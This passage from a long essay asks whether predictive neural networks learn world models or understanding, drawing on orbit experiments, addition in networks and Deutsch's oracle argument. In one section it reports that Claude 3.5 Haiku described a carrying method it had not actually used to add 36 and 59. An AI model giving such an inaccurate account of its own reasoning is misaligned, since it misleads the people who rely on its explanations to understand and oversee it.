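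Researchers have also given networks a second training task. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained some networks to output a planet's angular momentum as well as predict its next position. Angular momentum depends on the planet's mass, its distance from the star and its sideways speed, and it stays constant along an orbit. In five pairs of training runs, the second task reduced the average squared error in later positions from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. The networks didn't use their angular momentum outputs when predicting positions, so the extra training must have improved the predictor itself.

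Another of their networks worked with positions relative to the star and learned how its internal representation of each planet changes over time. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, it predicted the direction of the force better than an ordinary network did. It averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary network, on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is a right angle away. The predicted forces were still far from pointing at the star, and the result comes from a single pretraining run. The network with the most accurate positions also kept angular momentum less constant than a simpler one did, so better prediction did not always come with better physics.

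*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on positions and velocities, without any physical labels, picked out frequencies that varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991. This is close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law, under which a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to go round. Kepler knew this law decades before Newton explained it.

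### When good performance requires a world model

Theorists have proved that any learner that does well enough at enough tasks must have a world model. An early result is the 1970 Good Regulator Theorem, by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who also theorised about black boxes. It is usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But an agent can sometimes succeed without a model. For example, a heater that is always on will keep a room comfortable if the weather never changes.

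Later theorems exclude such cases by requiring success at a range of tasks. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. In 2025 they and their colleagues showed how to recover a model of the environment from the choices of an agent that is competent at every goal in a large family. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakened these conditions, so that the agent only has to do well on average and may choose partly at random.

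Nayebi's first theorem concerns an agent that can see the whole state of its environment. There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its actions affect what happens next, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time. The agent faces a series of bets, and in each one it must try an action in a given state n times, deciding beforehand whether a given result will follow at most k times or more than k times.

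Suppose the result has a probability of 0.7 and each bet covers n = 10 attempts. A good agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6, because the result is likely to occur at least seven times, and on "at most k" from k = 7 onwards. It has then chosen "more" seven times, and Nayebi's formula gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 1,000 attempts per bet, the agent switches near k = 700 and the estimate is very close to 0.7, so an agent that bets well must behave as if it knew the probability.

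The theorem limits how far such estimates can be from the truth. If δ is the average fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success, one version of the limit on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5δ,

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the first two terms come to 3.2 percentage points. When n = 1, the limit is useless. The agent then needs to know only whether the result is more likely than not, and it can bet perfectly without knowing whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

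Nayebi extends the argument to agents that observe only part of the state. Such an agent needs a memory that distinguishes between two histories if they call for clearly different bets. This case is closer to that of Vafa's transformer, which received the planets' positions but not their speeds or masses.

These theorems are compatible with the orbit experiments, partly because the theorems assume an agent that succeeds at many tasks. Vafa's transformer was trained on one task and had no actions to choose. It did badly on new tasks that depended on the state, so the theorems don't apply to it.

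The two lines of work also mean different things by "world model". Nayebi means an approximate list of how likely each result is after each action in each state, much like the table Ashby's experimenter compiles from a black box. The agent needn't store it in any particular form. A learner that perfectly predicted how planets continue along their ellipses would have such a model of undisturbed orbits without any notion of force.

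A learner's tasks determine how much of the world it has to represent. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, which was all that predicting legal moves had required.

Steering a spacecraft would require more than predicting a planet's motion, because the craft moves to a different ellipse every time its engines fire. A learner that could reliably steer to its destinations in many solar systems would have to represent, at least implicitly, how strongly gravity accelerates the craft at each point. It would then have a large part of what Newton's law provides, though possibly as an enormous table instead of a formula.

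Even perfect success at every one of Nayebi's bets leaves some questions about the mechanism open. In his example, two machines each secretly toss a fair coin. The first shows the result whichever of two buttons someone presses. The second shows the result if they press button 0 and the opposite if they press button 1. Both machines show heads half the time after either button, so no series of presses can tell them apart. Yet if someone presses button 0 and sees heads, pressing button 1 instead for the same toss would have shown heads on the first machine and tails on the second.

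## Addition learned from examples

Addition is a simpler test of a learner than planetary motion, because people know exactly how it works. In his 2007 parable *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky imagined a world whose people evolved the ability to count and add sheep but don't know how they do it, just as Aristotle could see without knowing how his visual cortex worked.

Their engineers build calculators by having experts type in a table of sums. The table covers numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred returns an error. Philosophers argue that these machines only simulate addition. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

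Yudkowsky meant all of the proposals to sound foolish. Some people want to store more sums, or to have a machine learn them by looking at sets of apples or reading the Web. Others favor evolution, brain scans or faster computers, and one of them expects computers to match the brain on 27 April 2031. One speaker recommends neural networks because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them". The engineers treat each number as an opaque label and lack the insight that a large number has parts. A computer chip can add two large numbers because it works on their individual digits.

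Yudkowsky drew two morals. The first is to beware of believing things you couldn't work out again. The calculators can play back the fact that 21 + 16 = 37, much as a student can repeat that light is waves, but they can't work it out. The second is to beware of clever schemes for getting around your ignorance. He thought such schemes fail because of obstacles that their inventors know too little to see, so the inventors should look for the missing insight instead.

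His example from the history of AI was a burglar alarm. If the alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglary, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Researchers invented dozens of special logics to handle this kind of reasoning and kept having to patch them. Judea Pearl's graphical models, which use probability to connect causes with evidence, handled all such cases the same way.

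### How big a table has to be

The calculators in the parable need 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table for adding any two of them needs 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. Each extra digit multiplies the table's size by a hundred, so a table for twenty-digit numbers would need 8.1 × 10³⁹ entries.

Someone who adds by carrying needs to know only the sums of the 100 pairs of digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and to add one when the previous column produced a carry. Each pair can occur with or without a carry, so there are 200 cases, however long the numbers are. In Moore's terms, the procedure is a machine with two states, "carry" and "no carry".

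In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood uses this difference in growth to work out when we can be sure that a black box isn't using a table. Outputs alone aren't enough to rule out a table, because a large enough one could produce any finite set of them. But a table must have an entry for every input we have tested, while a program that calculates its answers stays the same length. If we know the length of the black box's program, we can rule out a table by testing more inputs than a table of that length could hold.

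If we test N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table of them has 2N different entries, which take at least 2N log₂(2N) bits even with the best possible compression. For N = 502, this is 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that gets 502 such sums right can't be a table. Outputs that occur often can have shorter codes, so it is best to test sums with different answers. By the same method, a full table of three-digit sums would take about 26 million bits, while a program that adds by carrying can fit into a few thousand.

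Even if the program doesn't use a lookup table, it may compute something other than addition that agrees with addition on all 502 tests. One commenter objected that there is a spectrum between looking up and calculating, since a program might simplify its input by calculation and then look up the simplified input in a table. Harwood agreed, but thought that such a program would have captured something important about the function. Carrying also mixes the two, because it uses the same small table in every column.

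Another commenter saw calculation as just a very good way to compress a table. Harwood replied that a finite table has to end somewhere, and that beyond that point a program that looks up answers behaves differently from one that calculates them. In the parable, this difference appears when the calculators have to add two hundred and two hundred.

### Adding around a clock

Neural networks have learned to add from examples. Researchers have mostly studied this with modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Clock arithmetic uses 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

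The network began by memorising, so it soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers had first reported delayed improvements like this in 2022, under the name "grokking".

Harwood's argument couldn't have ruled out a table of stored answers here, because the network has more than 200,000 adjustable numbers, more than enough to hold all 12,769 answers. But the network correctly added pairs it had never been given, which is evidence against a table.

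Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and internal activity. We can follow the steps on an ordinary clock by adding 10 and 3.

1. The network places both numbers on a circle. On a clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. It combines them with two formulas from trigonometry:

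   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The results are 0.866 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The number 1 is at 30°, so its score is 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. It chooses the highest-scoring answer.

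With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart instead of one. If all the circles count equally, the right answer scores a total of 5, an answer that is one too high scores about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

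When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They also found that the network had been learning the circle method gradually, long before its test scores improved. The scores rose suddenly when training, which favoured small weights, removed the memorised answers.

The speaker in the parable had promised this. The people who first trained such networks didn't know how the networks added, and found out later by examining their internals. The explanation was good enough to use for building a network without training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes one so simple that its weights can be written down from a formula.

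### One method or several?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the method above the "clock" and described another, the "pizza", which other networks seemed to use. This method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on a clock, that point is (0.25, 0.067), in the direction of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 1 have their halfway points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line is nearest the point, or which slice of the pizza the point is in.

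This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. Networks solve this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. In one network that added with a modulus of 59, one circle gave 33% accuracy and three circles gave 91%.

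Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza method at once, and others did something more complicated.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

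Later that year, several of the same researchers published *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and found that the supposed clock started by adding the positions of the two points, as the pizza does. After examining hundreds of such circuits, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

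This sample is broader than those in the earlier accounts, though the central theorem covers only the network's first layer. Nobody disputes that the circles appear, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across these studies. They also appear when the numbers are given as pictures instead of symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add such numbers also came to rely on periodic features and the formulas in step 2.

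Unlike Ashby's experimenter, who had to work from outside a sealed box, these researchers could read every number inside theirs and knew exactly what the task was. They still disagreed about the mechanism, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same method. Two programs can share a general plan and differ in their steps, so whether the clock and the pizza are one mechanism or two depends partly on how detailed we want the description to be.

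### How a language model added 36 and 59

The networks described so far were trained only on sums, whereas language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a kind of helix. A helix circles while moving steadily forward, so it can record both a number's size and its position in a repeating cycle. The paper proposes that the models add using a version of the clock method.

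Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different mixture of methods in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer even when its estimate is off by several units.

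The last-digit path relies on a small memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do. The model can also use this table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The part of the network that responds to "6 plus 9" was also active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced that part's activity with the activity for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. So the model was using the table to work out the year, and had not just memorised the citation.

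When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers saw no sign that it had used this method, which is the one taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

Unlike people who follow a rule but can't state it, this model fluently described a rule it wasn't following. Its explanation is a good argument that the answer is 95, but it is wrong about what happened inside the model. Nobody could have discovered this from the conversation, because both methods give the same answer.

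Yudkowsky's first moral was about calculators that repeat stored answers they can't work out, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the answer but repeated a learned explanation of how to add. One reader of the parable had foreseen something like this, pointing out that although digital computers depend on addition at the most basic level, an AI running on one might not know how it adds unless a computer scientist told it.

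Anthropic's account of the model's method may be incomplete. The company says its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce some of what it shows. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work.

### Longer sums

A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to work out 36 + 59, but not the middle digits of a long sum. Language models also write numbers from left to right, so the first digit they write can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. For example, 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999, but 3,456 + 6,544 is 10,000.

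In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six models, most of them from 2025, random sums of up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. All six became less accurate as the numbers got longer. In most of the errors, the model either shifted one number sideways, as if it had misaligned the columns, or made a mistake about a carry in a column that added up to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% by OpenAI's GPT-5.

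About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of these risky carries. For some models, mistakes on them were nearly independent, so a model that gets each carry right 99% of the time will get all 15 right about 86% of the time. At 95% per carry, this falls to about 46%.

GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. This pattern doesn't follow from the rules of addition. Bie and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, which made it much more accurate. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the code or because it copied the result wrongly.

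Newer models do far better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested several on 220 problems, allowing up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked just like its right ones.

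### Did the builders need to understand?

By 2023, language models had made the parable look dated. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a reply from that year, praises the parable but says it "aged not so well". Several of the proposals the parable mocks, such as learning a vast network of relations from text on the Web, are close to how language models are made.

According to the reply, the problem is the comparison between arithmetic and intelligence. Language and the ability to generalise from examples are not part of arithmetic, so reading is an indirect way to learn to add. But they are part of intelligence, and people have written down most of what they know, so reading may be one of the best ways to become intelligent. The reply suggests that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to come from a single simple principle, which would have made the comparison a good one, and it acknowledges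 that he may still be right about that principle.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered, though in his essay on GPTs from the same year, he assumes that networks can learn a great deal from text.

Small networks had already learned modular addition from examples when the reply was written, and language models have since become good at long sums. The reply's statement that language models were still not very good at calculation is therefore too large a concession, because it leaves the parable unchallenged as an account of addition. The people in the parable could have supplied the examples, since they can add by instinct. But training consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers, so they would have needed a machine that adds in order to train a network to add. This circularity is specific to addition and doesn't arise when training a network to recognise faces.

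Readers of the parable have also discussed how much Yudkowsky got wrong. One pointed out that researchers did need some insight, because simple, fully connected networks didn't scale up well, and for images they had to find designs that suited the task. But the same reader thought that in games and language, researchers had mainly made general designs much larger without learning much about the subject, and that this counted against Yudkowsky. In 2021, another reader asked who had held one of the views mocked in the parable before it began to look right. Someone replied by naming the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that computers would match the brain's computing power by 2030, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

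So the builders had to understand how to train networks, but not how the trained network would add. The parable doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of understanding. Its second moral is wrong as a general rule, because people can sometimes get around their ignorance.

Researchers could train a network to add perfectly and still not know how it did so. Anthropic wrote of its own models in 2025 that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", which is almost what the speaker in the parable says. The speaker also predicted that the creators would never understand how their programs did arithmetic. This was too pessimistic, since researchers have now worked out a good deal of it, but they needed separate studies of the networks' internals to do so.

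### Adders built on purpose

Two projects from late 2026 show how understanding the mechanism helps a builder. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code build new parts into two small language models so that they could add numbers. The agent designed the parts and calculated their weights without training the models on examples. It could run its designs only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten attempts, five for each model, the modified model got every test sum right up to 30 digits.

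For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained the same models on 25,600 examples of up to 12 digits. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Length of the numbers | Trained on examples | Parts written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 digits | 91.5% | 100% |
| 13–20 digits | 13.0% | 100% |
| 21–30 digits | 0.0% | 100% |

The examples fit addition, but they also fit many rules that fail beyond 12 digits, and training found one of those. The agent was designing for a known rule, addition, and could also identify where its design might fail. A carry can pass through only a limited number of consecutive columns whose digits add up to 9. Depending on the attempt, a run of five to eight such columns may produce a wrong answer. The chance that a run of five starts at any given column is one in 100,000, so random tests will rarely reveal the fault.

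The agent is itself a trained network, and it had a manual with lessons from earlier attempts. The understanding that went into these adders therefore came partly from a program that nobody fully understands. The adders were predictable because a person or a program could describe how they worked.

Mohsenvand combined learning with a known procedure. An ordinary program lays out the sum in columns and gives a small network one column at a time. The network returns a digit and a carry, which the program writes down. Each of the two numbers has either a digit or a blank in the column, and there may or may not be a carry, so there are only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. The network learned all of them from examples, as it did for the other operations. On a set of 220 problems, the system solved all of them and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217.

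There are so few cases that Mohsenvand could check every one. A computer-checked proof shows that if the network gets each case right and the surrounding program is correct, it will add numbers of any length correctly. Moore's theorem that no finite test can identify an unknown machine doesn't apply here, because the machine's design is known. The design guarantees that the network receives nothing from earlier columns except the carry, so it can't work correctly for a million columns and then change.

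Mohsenvand also proved that this restriction is necessary. If a network has access to its earlier steps, as a language model does when it writes out its working, then for any finite set of tests, some possible network passes them all but gets a longer sum wrong.

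## An oracle that predicts everything and explains nothing

In *The Theory of Everything* (Deutsch, 1996), the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines an extraterrestrial scientist who visits Earth and leaves behind an "oracle" that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but gives no explanations.

Deutsch aimed the story at instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions. Instrumentalists regard a theory's explanation as a useful fiction at best. Feynman's Maya astronomer took roughly this view, and Deutsch found it in the physicist Steven Weinberg's writing about Einstein's theory of gravity. Weinberg wrote that the important thing is to predict the images on astronomers' photographic plates, and that it makes no difference whether we attribute them to gravitational fields or to curved space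 and time. If Weinberg were right, Deutsch argued, people who had the oracle would need theories only for entertainment.

Suppose these people want to build a spaceship that can reach the stars. If they give the oracle a design and the details of a test flight, it will predict how the ship performs, but it can't design the ship for them. If it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off, it can't tell them how to prevent the explosion. They have to understand how the ship is supposed to work before they can look for what might go wrong.

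Deutsch concluded that the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. Engineers could test ships in flight simulators that followed the oracle's predictions, without risking pilots, but they would still have to think of something to test. They would also have to describe each experiment in a language the oracle accepts, which might take longer than doing the experiment. Deutsch added that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but doesn't explain it.

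An oracle that predicts literally everything is impossible, because someone could wire a lamp to it so that the lamp always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Putnam used this trick against computable predictors, and it works against any oracle that announces its predictions in advance. But we can exclude such experiments without affecting Deutsch's argument, because spaceships don't normally depend on what an oracle has announced.

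### Searching instead of understanding

An instrumentalist can reply that Deutsch's engineers ask too few questions. If answers take little time or money to get, the engineers can submit millions of designs and build one that works.

Deutsch gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. He says nobody has tested it because it doesn't explain how the cure would work, and there are infinitely many theories like it. With the oracle, testing it would take only one question. Suppose there are 400,000 kinds of plant and 10,000 diseases. At a thousand questions per second, we could check a kilogram of every plant against every disease in 46 days. Every cure on the resulting list would work, though nobody would know why. But if the cures required two plants together, checking all the pairs would take about 25,000 years.

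Searching is much easier when the oracle's answers show how close a design came to working. Suppose a spaceship design consists of 100 choices between two options. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible designs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. But if each choice raises or lowers the height the ship reaches, regardless of the other choices, the engineers can start with any design, change one choice at a time and keep the improvements. They then need only 101 questions. If a single wrong choice always destroys the ship on the launch pad, every failed design gets the same answer, and the engineers can only keep guessing. Real designs are probably somewhere in between, and an engineer who understands the ship can better judge which choices to change together.

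The oracle can predict any experiment, so the engineers can also ask it what a pressure gauge in each tank would read during the flight. If the pressure in one tank shoots up just before the explosion, they can ask about the same flight with a larger valve. Or they can ask what they would see if they opened a sealed machine, which would settle whether it has three gears or five. Deutsch would say that anyone who thinks of putting a gauge in a tank already has a theory about explosions. This is a good reply for the first few gauges, but a program could put gauges everywhere and vary the parts one by one.

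Robots already do some searching of this kind in laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Eve, a robot that tested compounds as possible drugs and used each round's results to choose the next. An earlier robot, Adam, studied yeast genes and chose experiments to decide between explicit hypotheses. A program like Eve could query the oracle instead of running experiments, and find drugs without any hypothesis about why they work.

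Yet King doesn't think that prediction alone is enough for science. People normally choose a predictive model's problem, how to describe its inputs and how to measure its success. Similarly, somebody has to decide that a spaceship is worth building and which 100 choices make up a design.

The story also has a loophole. Putting a thousand engineers to work for ten years is a possible experiment, and the report they write is part of its outcome. An oracle that could predict this outcome could print the report, including a design and an explanation of the design. Deutsch could object that nobody can describe a thousand engineers precisely enough for the oracle. He could also say that the explanation would still come from people devising theories, even if the people were hypothetical. But by making the second objection, he would concede that we could get new theories by consulting the oracle,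 which he had denied.

### Is explanation only compact prediction?

An instrumentalist can also argue that explaining is just an efficient way of predicting. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan for this is "comprehension is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces the idea through information theory and machine learning. It cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who thinks predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality behind it. To predict the end of a detective story, for example, a program has to work out who did it.

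Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, support part of this view. They argue that the qualities people value in explanations all fit into one Bayesian framework, which uses probability to weigh hypotheses against evidence. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, disagrees, arguing that finding explanations is a separate goal of science and that looking for simple or unifying hypotheses can't replace it.

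Deutsch is stricter still. He thinks someone who memorises a formula for the planets' positions understands planetary motion no better than someone who memorises an archive of them, even though the formula lets them calculate infinitely many positions that no archive contains. In his view, general relativity gives understanding because it describes something real, the curvature of space and time, and the predictions are merely some of its consequences.

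The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021), in *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, found several of Deutsch's arguments unconvincing. Deutsch says good explanations are hard to vary because every part has a role. He thinks this differs from simplicity, since "the gods did it" is simple but explains nothing. Ngo replies, following Yudkowsky, that "the gods did it" is simple only while it predicts nothing. To predict the data, it would have to list everything the gods did, which would make it about as long as the data. So "hard to vary" seems to mean much the same as "simple".

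Deutsch also points out that even if we can predict the outcome of a magic trick, we want to know how the magician does it. Ngo thinks the example doesn't help much in choosing between scientific theories, because a theory that only predicts can be a valuable step towards a fuller one. Newton's law didn't explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but it prepared the way for theories that did. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, credits Gauss with a deeper account, in which a body's influence spreads evenly in all directions. At twice the distance, it covers a sphere with four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong.

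Ngo's third objection is that Deutsch doesn't say why we should trust an explanation less if somebody invented it after seeing the results. Deutsch values explanations that have passed strict tests because existing knowledge constrains them tightly, but the same knowledge also constrains an explanation invented afterwards. Ngo's own answer is that hindsight makes people overestimate how well their theories explain what they already know, so they need to make predictions in advance.

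Despite these objections, Ngo accepts the argument about the oracle and thinks it also counts against Solomonoff's method of prediction. The program to which that method gives the most weight might be a simulation of our whole world, nearly as hard to understand as the world itself. In some sense the program would contain general relativity, but extracting the theory from it might be harder than discovering the theory by studying the world.

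In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader suggested that someone with the unlimited computing power this method requires could just combine the predictions of all the programs, and would see no point in asking what really exists. Only learners with limited computing power have to group things together and then feel that the groups need explaining. Another reader answered that people can value a true picture of reality for its own sake. The first reader may well be right, but that doesn't help the instrumentalist much, because everybody who might consult the oracle has limited computing power.

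The shortest description isn't always the easiest to understand, either. Queloz and Beckmann give an example from logic. In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single operation, "not both", can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if". If we write it as ↑, then "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

The list of basic operations is as short as it can be, but ordinary reasoning becomes longer and much harder to follow. We therefore need to count the length of the rules and the length of what we still have to write when using them. For data D and a hypothesis H, a hypothesis compresses the data if

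L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is length in bits and L(D | H) is what remains to be written once we have the hypothesis. For the box with ten switches, a full table takes 1,024 bits and an odd-number rule only 10. If the box breaks the rule at three settings, listing them takes about 30 more bits, and the total of 40 is still far below 1,024.

Compression can also capture the wrong thing. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who copies Tycho Brahe's records of the planets in shorthand. The copy is shorter because the stenographer uses patterns in the notation, which don't help predict where Venus will be. Kepler's laws shorten the records by using patterns in how the planets move. So if understanding involves compression, it matters what the compressed description is about.

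### Can a prediction do without explanation?

Deutsch went further in a footnote to *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), writing that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". An experiment can test a theory only if the theory explains which other factors might distort the result and which can't.

This applies to the oracle's users too. An engineer who describes a test flight to the oracle will mention the fuel but probably not the colour of the seats. If the colour mattered, the description would fit several flights with different outcomes, and the oracle would have no single outcome to predict. The engineer is therefore relying on some idea of what affects the outcome.

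Deutsch is right that predictions depend on assumptions like this, but the assumptions can explain very little. The Maya table for Venus depends on the assumption that the harvest doesn't affect the planet, which explains almost nothing about Venus. The engineers could also test some of their assumptions by asking the oracle about two flights that differ only in the colour of the seats. They couldn't check every detail, so they would have to start with some candidate family. But Deutsch defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists, how it behaves and how that accounts for what we observe, and a candidate family can be much less than that.

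### Would the oracle itself understand?

Deutsch asked what people could do with the oracle. Whether the oracle itself would understand anything depends partly on what understanding is, and three recent accounts define it in ways that could apply to a machine.

On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the thing, and the system can derive predictions from the model. Freeborn suggests testing for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a picture, and checking whether the system's predictions are still right. Compression is another sign that a system has done more than memorise, as in Harwood's argument about lookup tables.

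Deutsch doesn't say how the oracle works. If it is a lookup table of experiments and results, it is always right but, by Freeborn's criteria, understands nothing. If it turns each description into a physical state and calculates what happens next from the laws of physics, it meets all four criteria, even though it never explains anything. Changing irrelevant details in the descriptions wouldn't show which kind of oracle we had, because both would always be right. Freeborn calls this account of understanding deliberately thin and leaves open a stronger kind that requires correct predictions about interventions, but Deutsch's oracle would make those too.

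Queloz and Beckmann similarly say that to understand a subject is to have a mental model of its structure that helps to predict and compress the data. They also say we care about understanding because we constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from. A record of past successes takes a long time to collect and may come only from easy cases. It is quicker to ask people to explain a principle or say what would happen if something were different. We therefore prefer understanding that can be "displayed, challenged, and taught". Training a system only to predict doesn't favor this kind of understanding, so the system may end up with what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to communicate.

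They list five signs of understanding. The oracle shows three of them: it predicts accurately, handles hard cases and answers questions about what would happen if things were different. The fourth is that a system's mistakes follow a pattern, but the oracle makes none. It fails only the fifth, because it can't explain the principles behind its answers. Its understanding is therefore opaque at best. People in Deutsch's story can still trust the oracle, because he stipulates that it is always right. But people who really received such a device could judge it only by its record, and Moore showed that no finite series of tests can identify an unknown machine.

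The same two philosophers had earlier proposed to look for understanding inside the machine. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels, each with its own kind of internal mechanism:

1. At the conceptual level, one internal feature stands for the same thing under many descriptions. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model declared that it was the bridge.
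2. At the second level, which concerns the state of the world, the model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes.
3. At the level of principles, a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts. The network that learned to add around a clock is an example.

To apply this account to the oracle, we would have to inspect its internals or ask it what we would find there. A lookup table wouldn't reach any of the levels. An oracle that calculated the motion of every particle would have principles, but its calculation wouldn't have to represent a valve or a spaceship. Those concepts might appear only in the part that reads the question and writes the answer. Such an oracle could predict the motion of every particle in an explosion without representing the faulty valve as a cause.

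| Account | What understanding requires | Oracle with a lookup table | Oracle that calculates from physical laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeborn | Predictions derived from a model without memorising | no | yes |
| Queloz and Beckmann | A model of the subject's structure, preferably one that people can share | no | yes, but opaque |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Internal concepts, facts or principles | no | principles, perhaps few concepts |

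Under all three accounts, the second oracle could understand something. Deutsch would probably say this doesn't matter, because the people consulting the oracle would still lack the explanation and would be no better off than if they had the table.

### Hurricane forecasts

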